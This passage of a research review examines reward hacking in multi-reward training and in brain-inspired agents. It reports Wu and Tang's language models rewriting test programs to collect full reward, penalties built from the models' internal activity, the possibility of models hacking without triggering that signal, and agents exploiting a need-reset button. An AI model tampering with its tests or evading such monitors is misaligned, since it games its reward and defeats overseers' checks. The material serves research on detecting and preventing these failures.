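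Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, maximizes one objective while keeping the others above chosen thresholds. A safety threshold stops the model from sacrificing safety for helpfulness, but it does not stop the model from exploiting errors in the helpfulness score. Agnihotri's comparisons with other methods concern trade-offs between objectives, so they do not show whether the thresholds reduce reward hacking.

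### Balancing goals without measuring hacking

Other recent work on training with several rewards also aims at better trade-offs. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on different goals. Harmlessness is the share of answers that were safe, and helpfulness is how often an answer beat one from the starting model:

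| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| Both together, from 16 sampled answers per prompt | 99.5% | 54.4% |
| Both together, from 64 sampled answers per prompt | 99.4% | 54.3% |

Sampling more answers did not improve the balance. The researchers blame prompts that test only one goal. When a prompt is dangerous and contains no legitimate request, a stock refusal scores well on safety. More than 30 percent of answers to such prompts received the lowest mark for helpfulness. The researchers therefore rewrite prompts to combine a safety problem with a legitimate request, so an answer has to handle both. They report that this raises the average reward by 4.6 percent when the model trains on all the goals at once.

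Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, change which answers the model learns from. For each reward, they calculate how far an answer scored above or below other answers to the same prompt. Their stricter rule discards any answer that is above average on one reward and below average on another. A softer rule keeps answers on which the rewards mostly agree:

agreement = |sum of the weighted scores| ÷ sum of their absolute values

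With equal weights, scores of +3 and −1 give an agreement of 0.5, while +3 and +1 give 1. Liu and colleagues wanted faster learning, and they report improvements in using software tools and in balancing helpfulness with safety.

This rule would have mixed effects on reward hacking. Suppose an exploit scores +3 on one reward and −1 on another. A sum would encourage the exploit, while the strict rule would neither encourage nor discourage it. If the scores were +1 and −3, the sum would discourage the exploit, but the strict rule would still do neither. Both rules would encourage an exploit that raised both scores.

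Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, train models directly on a separate set of comparisons for each goal. They adjust each training update to reduce conflict between the goals, but limit the adjustment so that no goal gets more weight than the user chose. They report better trade-offs in summarization and safety across three families of models.

Better trade-offs can make a model more useful, but they are weak evidence about overoptimization, because an evaluator that has the same errors as the reward signals would not detect it.

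### A penalty from the model's internal activity

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) counted reward hacks by small language models trained to solve programming problems. The models received a reward of 0.5 if their code compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. They could also rewrite the program that ran the tests, which let them tamper with the reward function itself rather than just exploit its flaws. Nobody told them to do this, but a model that replaced the tests with a command that always succeeded received the full 3.5.

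Early in training, the models often rewrote the tests, but their code still failed checks in the new tests. They then mostly tried to solve the problems. When that brought little reward, they went back to rewriting the tests and learned to remove the checks altogether. When the problems were easier, one of the two main models kept solving them honestly. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to learning, both models turned to hacking sooner.

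Wu and Tang detected hacking from the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They wrote pairs of sentences about taking or avoiding shortcuts, none of them about programming. In one pair, a worker paid per closed support ticket either closes tickets without fixing anything or fixes the problems. They averaged the difference in internal activity between the two kinds of sentence to get a "shortcut" direction. An attempt scored higher the further its internal activity lay in that direction, and these scores separated hacks from other attempts very well.

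The researchers then used the score to reduce the reward for suspicious attempts before the model learned from them. If z is how many standard deviations an attempt's score is above the average for the same problem, the two versions in the main experiment were:

subtracting: new reward = reward − 2 × z

scaling: new reward = reward × (1 − 2 ÷ (1 + e^−z))

Subtracting and scaling both apply only when z is above 0. For a successful hack with z = 1, subtracting reduces the reward from 3.5 to 1.5, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest attempt that compiles but fails. Scaling reduces it to −1.6, so the honest failure gets a higher reward.

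The table shows how often the trained models hacked when they could edit the tests, and how many problems they solved when they could not:

| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacked | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacked | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut activity removed while writing | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Shortcut penalty, subtracting | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
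| Penalty from an outside language model | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Shortcut penalty, scaling | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No access to the tests during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The scaling penalty prevented most of the hacking and preserved much of the models' ability to solve problems. It gave similar results with two newer models, cutting hacking from 79 to 18 percent in Qwen3-4B and from 75 to 16 percent in Qwen3-8B. It also did little harm when there was nothing to hack. Phi-4-mini, trained without access to the tests, solved 15.0 percent of problems with the penalty and 15.2 percent without it.

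Here the two signals come from different sources. A model can pass the tests by rewriting them, but this does not automatically change the internal activity that the penalty measures. The outside language model also had a separate source of information, since it read each attempt and judged whether the attempt exploited the tests. It did nearly as well as the best version of the internal penalty.

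However, the internal signal comes from the model being trained, and the penalty rewards the model for lowering it, so the model might learn to hack without the usual shortcut activity. Wu and Tang found that the direction stayed almost the same during ordinary training and during training that produced hacking, but this does not show that it would remain stable during long training with the penalty. The penalty also compares attempts at a problem only with each other, so if every attempt is a hack, those with below-average shortcut scores keep their full reward.

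Preventing the model from editing the tests worked much better than any penalty, and Wu and Tang agree that this is generally simpler. They used their setup to study hacking under controlled conditions. The method would be more useful for hacks that developers cannot block by restricting access, but this experiment did not test those.

### Does every new signal create something new to exploit?

Adding a reward can give a model a new way to score highly without doing the task well. A safety score rewards stock refusals, and a factual accuracy score encourages summaries that say very little. The danger is greatest when the rewards are summed, as in the boat example.

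Suppose each of five signals has a 10 percent chance of overrating a particular bad answer, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one overrates it is 41 percent, but the chance that all five do is only 0.001 percent. The lowest score is therefore much less likely to be too high than the sum of the scores. If the signals always make the same errors, both chances are 10 percent, and using five signals is no better than using one.

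Taking the lowest score can also penalize good answers. If each signal has a 10 percent chance of underrating a particular good answer, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of them will underrate it. This may be why Eisenstein and colleagues found that the lowest score usually worked worse than the mean, whereas Coste and colleagues found it useful when many labels were wrong. The best rule for combining scores depends on whether the signals overrate or underrate answers more often.

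The gains in these experiments therefore seem to come mainly from independent information, and the combining rule determines how much of it the model can ignore. Wu and Tang's two penalties used the same shortcut score, but one left Phi-4-mini hacking 65 percent of the time and the other 25 percent. The number of signals matters less once there are a few. Rubrics, for example, break a judgment into a list of criteria. If one language model checks ten criteria, an answer that misleads it about one may mislead it about the others, so the ten scores are not independent.

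Developers can also collect new information after the agent has found an exploit. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, do this in control tasks rather than language models. They train an agent on a flawed reward function, then collect preferences between its behavior and that of a reference policy. From these comparisons they learn a correction:

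repaired reward = original reward + correction

The method mainly lowers the reward for behavior that the original reward function overrated, then retrains the agent and repeats. On a set of tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, it matched or outperformed the alternatives and needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward function from scratch. The agent still maximizes a single number, but the comparisons cover behavior it has learned. They help only if the person judging can recognize the exploit. People who watched the robot claw on a screen wrongly thought it had grasped the object.

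## Do agents built on these brain theories resist gaming?

Engineers developed most of these methods for language models without reference to the brain, but other researchers have built agents on theories of animal motivation and neuromodulation. Some of these agents earn reward for meeting artificial needs, some learn about reward and punishment separately, and some use signals named after neuromodulators to adjust how they learn and explore. Most designers wanted better performance or faster adaptation. Metoyer's experiments are unusual because they gave the agent an easy way to cheat.

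### Rewards for meeting needs

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin worked out the standard form of homeostatic reward in papers from 2011 and 2014. The agent has internal quantities, such as its energy level, and each has a set point. Its drive measures how far it is from those set points. As *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) explains, the reward is proportional to the fall in drive from one step to the next:

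reward = drive before the step − drive after the step

Suppose an agent's only need is hunger, which stands at 0.5, and its drive is hunger squared, or 0.25. Eating until hunger reaches 0 pays 0.25. As hunger climbs back to 0.5, the agent loses the same 0.25 bit by bit, so its next meal only makes up the loss. Over a whole episode, these gains and losses cancel out:

total reward = drive at the start − drive at the end

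Drive cannot fall below zero, so total reward cannot exceed the starting drive, whatever the agent does. Metoyer proves that discounting does not raise this limit. The agent therefore can't gain by repeatedly letting a need return and relieving it again.

### A button that satisfies every need

Metoyer tested whether the cap keeps an agent on task. In the DoorKey task, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The agent gets a reward of up to 1 for succeeding, and less if it takes longer.

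The agent also has three needs, which grow at every step. Seeing something new slightly relieves one, picking up the key relieves another, and opening the door relieves the third. All three start at 0.5, so the drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and the total reward from relief can never exceed that.

In some runs, the agent had an extra action that reset all its needs to zero. Without this action, agents solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs and KeyCorridor in 20 of 20. With it, they solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 and KeyCorridor in none of 20.

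Under the usual training settings, agents with no artificial needs solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding slowly growing needs raised this to 20 of 20, because relieving the needs rewarded useful steps along the way. When agents also had the reset action, which let them satisfy the needs themselves, they solved it in 1 of 20 runs, fewer than with no needs.

Yet solving the task was the better policy. An agent that fails can earn at most 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that, with the reset action available, every layout had a solution that earned at least 1.46. The best solutions used the reset once or twice before finishing the task. The agents trained on DoorKey earned only about 0.7.

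A better optimizer would have solved the task in this case, whereas in Africa and Ting's proof it would tamper more reliably, because tampering earns more reward at every step than doing the task as intended.

### Why the cap did not protect the learner

The cap limits how much the best policy can gain from tampering, but a learner starts by acting almost at random and gradually shifts toward whatever seems to help. A random agent with seven actions would press the reset about 91 times in 640 steps. That is probably enough to keep its needs low and collect most of the available relief, although Metoyer did not measure this directly.

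The trained agents collected 93 to 96 percent of the cap in DoorKey while still choosing almost at random. They did not press the reset compulsively. When their needs grew slowly, they pressed it on 6 to 10 percent of steps, less than the 14 percent expected by chance. They usually picked up the key but seldom opened the door.

Never finding the goal doesn't explain the failures either, because half the runs reached it within about 27,000 of their two million training steps. But only 7 of the 77 runs that reached the goal and later failed had partly learned to reach it before their success declined.

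Metoyer suspects that frequent, immediate relief outweighed the rare reward for finishing. The learning algorithm, PPO, rescales the learning signals in each batch, so many small bursts of relief could make an occasional success count for less. Turning rescaling off could not test this explanation, because agents with the reset action still failed but agents with only the task reward could not learn DoorKey either. PPO's other settings stayed almost the same throughout, so a learner that explores differently might avoid this failure.

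Metoyer's reset removes the agents' needs, whereas the electrical current in Olds's experiments left hungry rats hungry. The agents had the limit that the rats lacked, but they still neglected the task.

### Charging for the reset

Metoyer then subtracted a cost from the agent's reward each time it used the reset in DoorKey:

| Cost per use | Runs that solved the task | Steps spent on the reset (median) |
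|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

With a penalty of 0.1 for resetting, the agents learned the task in every run, though more slowly than agents without a reset action. Metoyer had predicted that most runs would still fail at this penalty. In a smaller, simplified version of the task, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, which is consistent with the sharp change in results between 0.01 and 0.1.

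Punishment was less reliable in the Geneva mice. Most kept pressing a lever to stimulate their dopamine neurons despite shocks, unless a drug raised their serotonin. The two results are hard to compare because the software agents were penalized from the start of training, while the mice had learned to press the lever before the shocks began.

A designer can penalize only the tampering they can detect. Anyone who could detect every use of this reset could probably remove the reset instead, which would work at least as well.

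### Picking up the same key again and again

The cap helped more against the agents' other exploit, repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up. With rescaling turned off, Metoyer gave some agents a fixed bonus for each pick-up, with no limit on the total. In all 20 runs, these agents learned to repeat the exploit, averaging about 297 pick-ups per episode. In 40 comparable runs, agents with the homeostatic reward never developed this habit.

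With rescaling on, persistent repetition in DoorKey was more common when the needs grew faster. It appeared in none of 20 runs when needs grew by 1/160 per step, in 9 of 20 at 1/40, and in 18 of 20 at 1/30. The repetition did not produce a net gain in reward. When Metoyer replayed agents trained with even faster growth, they kept one need low while the other two stayed near their maximum, and they lost more than 1 unit of homeostatic reward per episode. In KeyCorridor, repeated pick-ups appeared early in training and then almost entirely disappeared.

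These are small tasks with a single learning algorithm, but they show that a cap can make cheating a poor policy without preventing a learner from getting stuck in it. Arguments for homeostatic reward tend not to separate these two effects.

### Can agents keep several needs in balance?

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) argues that limited objectives should reduce an agent's incentive for extreme actions, because too much of something good becomes harmful even by the agent's own measure. Pihlakas built small grid worlds to test whether agents can pursue such objectives. In some, an agent loses points when its food or water level is too low or too high. In others, it must also collect gold or silver, which have no upper limit, or share food with a second agent.

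The table compares agents in layouts they had not seen during training. The trained agents learned by reinforcement for about a million steps, and their column shows the best of nine versions. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, had one practice episode and one test episode.

| Benchmark | Random actions | Best trained agent | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect food without limit | 0.9 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
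| Keep food in range | −90.8 | −90.7 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| Keep food and water in range | −181.8 | −182.1 | −185.5 | 16.1 |
| Food, water, gold and silver | −176.5 | −173.5 | −167.6 | 16.8 |

The agents were almost perfect at collecting without limit, but no better than random at keeping food in range. Simple handwritten rules did well, so the goal was achievable. The totals combine penalties for deficiency and excess, so it is unclear from them whether the agents consumed too much or too little.

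In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested language models using only numbers, without a map. At each step, Claude 3.5 Haiku or GPT-4o-mini received its current levels, past actions and the resulting rewards, then chose how much to consume. The model earned 1 point for each unit consumed, but once the distance from the target exceeded 10, it lost 10 points for every unit of that distance. Each model had 10 runs of 100 steps per benchmark.

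Both models mostly succeeded with one need, but with two independent needs they often started well and then drove one level far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o-mini balanced both needs for about 40 steps, then kept adding to one until it was 227 units too high. In another, it raised its consumption by 5 units at almost every step, until it was taking 325 units in one step and had overshot by nearly 11,000. It was then earning 325 points for consumption and losing about 110,000 for excess.

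Another benchmark used two resources with diminishing returns. The model could collect 10 units per step and lost points if its totals became unbalanced. Claude 3.5 Haiku spent the last 90 steps of one run collecting only the first resource, ending with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the second. Its last 10 units added about 0.9 points, while 10 units of the second resource would have added about 6.3 and reduced the imbalance penalty. Telling the models to balance the resources helped but did not eliminate such failures.

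This looks like overoptimization, except that the measured reward was getting worse too. Pihlakas and Kuriakose acknowledge that it is not true specification gaming (reward hacking), because the action that earned the most was always the desired one. They suggest the models may have been continuing the pattern of their own earlier actions.

The models also received their rewards as text and were not trained on them, so the experiment tests whether a prompted model can follow a limited goal for 100 steps, not whether training with homeostatic rewards prevents gaming. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better.

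### Separate learners for reward and punishment

The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an extension of homeostatic agents in which separate sub-agents each learn to satisfy one need and compete to choose the next action. Another approach separates good outcomes from bad ones, which is closer to the opponency theories of dopamine and serotonin.

*Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Uchibe, 2026) describes an architecture of this kind called MaxPain. It splits an ordinary reward by sign, sending positive rewards to one learner and negative rewards to another. The reward learner estimates future rewards assuming the agent will take the best available actions, while the punishment learner estimates future punishments assuming it will take the worst ones.

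Suppose a robot that hits a wall receives a reward of −0.1 and stays where it was, and the discount factor is 0.9. If nothing else is nearby, an ordinary learner values every square near the wall at 0, because the robot can avoid hitting it. The punishment learner values a square beside the wall as if the robot would keep hitting the wall, which gives −0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = −1. A square one step further away is worth −0.9 and the next −0.81, so these negative values form a buffer around the wall.

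The robot then chooses actions from a weighted mixture of the reward-seeking and punishment-avoiding policies. The worst-case estimates make the robot more cautious than it would be if it simply added up rewards and punishments. In earlier experiments, MaxPain and its successors learned faster at first and explored more safely.

In those earlier versions, the two learners developed largely independently and interacted mainly when the robot chose an action. Wang and Uchibe let each learner influence the other during training. The reward learner starts from the probabilities that the punishment-avoiding policy gives to each action, then adjusts them by value:

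chance of an action = companion's chance × e^(sharpness × value) ÷ the sum of the same term over all actions

Suppose a shortcut is worth 1 and a safer detour 0.9, and the punishment-avoiding policy takes the shortcut 10 percent of the time. At a sharpness of 1, the reward learner takes the shortcut about 11 percent of the time. At a sharpness of 50, it takes the shortcut about 94 percent of the time, because the small difference in value then outweighs the punishment-avoiding policy's preference for the detour.

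The same formula underlies the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting behavior, where the reference is usually a fixed model. Wang and Uchibe's agent instead uses a companion learner as the reference, which changes during training and can be badly wrong at the beginning. Without a correction, the agent settled too early on shortcuts and learned too little about punishment. Wang and Uchibe therefore mix the companion's choices with random ones. They also store the two learners' experience separately, so that the punishment learner still has enough examples when the agent succeeds in avoiding punishment.

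The tests used a simulated robot in three mazes, with a reward of 5 for reaching a goal and a penalty of 0.5 for each collision. An ordinary single-reward learner took the longest paths and collided most often. The new method's path lengths were competitive and its collision rates were steadier than its predecessor's, although it learned slightly more slowly at first. But a single-reward learner that averaged over possible actions also had far fewer collisions than the ordinary one, so some of the safety gain does not require separate punishment learning.

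Neither these robot tests nor the earlier grid-world tests involved tampering or a deliberately flawed reward. Splitting a reward by its sign adds no information about what the designer wanted. If a boat earns points and no penalties for circling in a lagoon, the punishment learner has no penalty to learn from. If the game also penalized collisions, the worst-case estimates might keep the boat away from a crowded lagoon, but only because somebody had specified that penalty.

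The punishment learner could encourage tampering. If the robot covered its collision sensor, hitting a wall would no longer register, and even the worst sequence of actions would be worth 0. The punishment-avoiding policy would then favor covering the sensor, much as Byrnes's camper might learn to avoid spiders by keeping his eyes shut. Experimenters could test this by adding a sensor-covering action to the mazes and counting collisions with a separate instrument.

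### Learning settings named after brain chemicals

A third group of agents uses Doya's idea that neuromodulators control the settings of a learning algorithm. Lee, Liebana and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, combined it with theories that link acetylcholine and noradrenaline to uncertainty. Their agent contains several learners that estimate the same payoffs, and it sets two numbers from their estimates:

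learning rate = disagreement ÷ (disagreement + noise)

inverse temperature = 1 ÷ average disagreement

Disagreement is the variance among the learners' estimates, which indicates how much the agent still has to learn. Noise is the variance of the payoffs. If disagreement is 4 and noise is 1, the learning rate is 0.8 and the inverse temperature is 0.25, so the agent learns quickly and explores widely. Once disagreement falls to 0.1, the learning rate is about 0.09 and the inverse temperature is 10.

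Lee and colleagues tested the agent on a choice among five options whose payoffs sometimes changed without warning. Across 210 runs, it lost more than two standard methods did immediately after a change, but it performed better than they did by the end of each period and lost less overall. Its learning rate and exploration rose after changes and then declined, as intended. It performed even better when the researchers gave it the true amount of noise or uncertainty.

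Lee and colleagues gave their agent no serotonin signal because they did not think the evidence about serotonin converged on one role, so the agent does not test Doya's proposal about patience.

Fumarola and Ruan, in *Mood Manifolds*, did use serotonin, but not to set the discount factor. Their agent has three adjustable numbers. The "dopamine" number multiplies the prediction error, one "serotonin" number rewards more varied choices, and the other subtracts a penalty near danger:

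adjusted reward = reward − serotonin risk setting × danger

The researchers trained agents in a maze with ghosts and in rooms with lava and spikes. The results for the rooms show the trade-off:

| Setting | Return | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 94 | 4.1% |
| High "dopamine" | 116 | 12.3% |
| High "serotonin" | 85 | 1.3% |
| Both high | 105 | 4.9% |

Fumarola and Ruan describe these numbers as controls that an operator could change while the agent is running. But the numbers appear only in the learning rules, so changing them would not affect a trained agent until it was trained further. In their experiments, they trained agents from scratch for each of 36 combinations of the numbers.

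Another common aim is to help a network learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Mei, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2025) review ways to do this with several neuromodulators in *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks*. Their own example uses dopamine-like reward processing and noradrenaline-like flexibility to improve performance on a task where the network must respond to some signals and hold back for others. The example does not test whether the network can exploit its reward.

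### Does the biological label do any work?

Brain research can suggest which quantities should control which of an agent's settings. Lee and colleagues used it that way, and their agent adapted well. But the formulas would work equally well without any reference to acetylcholine or noradrenaline. The learning-rate rule resembles one from the Kalman filter, an established engineering method for estimating changing quantities from noisy measurements.

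The label also leaves designers a lot of freedom. Doya linked more noradrenaline to less random choice, whereas Lee and colleagues linked a higher slow background level of it to more random choice. Both had experimental reasons, since they were considering different patterns of noradrenaline activity. In Fumarola and Ruan's agent, multiplying the prediction error by four has the same effect on a value estimate as multiplying the learning rate by four. The danger penalty is an ordinary change to the reward function.

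The best way to check whether the biological part matters is to remove only that part. Metoyer did something close to this by comparing agents whose needs grew back with agents whose needs did not. The first group first solved DoorKey after a median of about 312,000 steps and the second after about 283,000, but the difference was not significant. The satiation reward therefore seems to have helped because it rewarded agents for picking up keys and opening doors, not because their needs built up again as an animal's do.

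*ZenBrain* (Bering, 2026) shows how hard it can be to evaluate a component with a biological name. It describes a memory system for language-model agents that includes a "NeuromodulatorEngine", which runs in a private product. Bering tested this component's contribution only by removing a simulated stand-in from a simulation. In a separate test with 500 questions, a simplified version of the system answered 47.7 percent correctly, while two rivals scored 48.4 and 47.2 percent. Neither test shows what the actual component contributes.

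### Which agents had a chance to cheat?

| Design | What the experimenters measured | Deliberate opportunity to game the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Metoyer's artificial needs | Task success, use of the reset, repeated pick-ups | Yes, by wireheading and reward hacking |
| Pihlakas's grid worlds | Balance of needs, collection and sharing | No |
| Pihlakas and Kuriakose's language-model tests | Distance from targets and balance of resources | No |
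| Wang and Uchibe's reward and punishment learners | Path length and collisions | No |
| Lee and colleagues' adaptive settings | Payoffs lost when conditions changed | No |
| Fumarola and Ruan's dopamine and serotonin settings | Return, collisions and deaths | No |

Good results in the last five rows are therefore not evidence that an agent resists gaming. An agent that avoids walls or adapts quickly is better for many purposes, but it might exploit a flawed reward as readily as an ordinary agent would.

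### Could slower learning limit overoptimization?

Lee and colleagues' formula could speed up an agent's learning of an exploit. It raises the learning rate when the learners disagree, and a newly discovered exploit could make them disagree. The formula also slows learning when payoffs are noisy, but if the exploit paid the same amount every time, estimated noise would fall toward zero and the learning rate would approach 1.

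A designer could reverse the rule so that disagreement slowed learning, but this would mainly delay when the agent learns an exploit. Suppose an exploit always gives a reward of 10 and the agent initially expects 0. At a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate reaches 9 after about 22 attempts. At 0.01, it takes about 230. The delay would help if somebody noticed the exploit and stopped training. Otherwise, the agent would eventually reach the same estimate.

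Lee and colleagues' exploration formula could make overoptimization worse. Under the formula, an average disagreement of 0.05 between learners gives an inverse temperature of 20, and 0.0033 gives 300. In the earlier toy system with three answers, raising the inverse temperature from 20 to 300 halved average quality. As the learners came to agree about the flawed reward, the inverse temperature would continue to rise past its best value.

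These rules respond to uncertainty about how much reward an action will bring, not about whether the reward reflects what the designer wanted. Coste and colleagues tested a penalty for disagreement among reward models, which comes closer because it responds to doubt about how good an answer is. But it cannot detect mistakes that all the models share.
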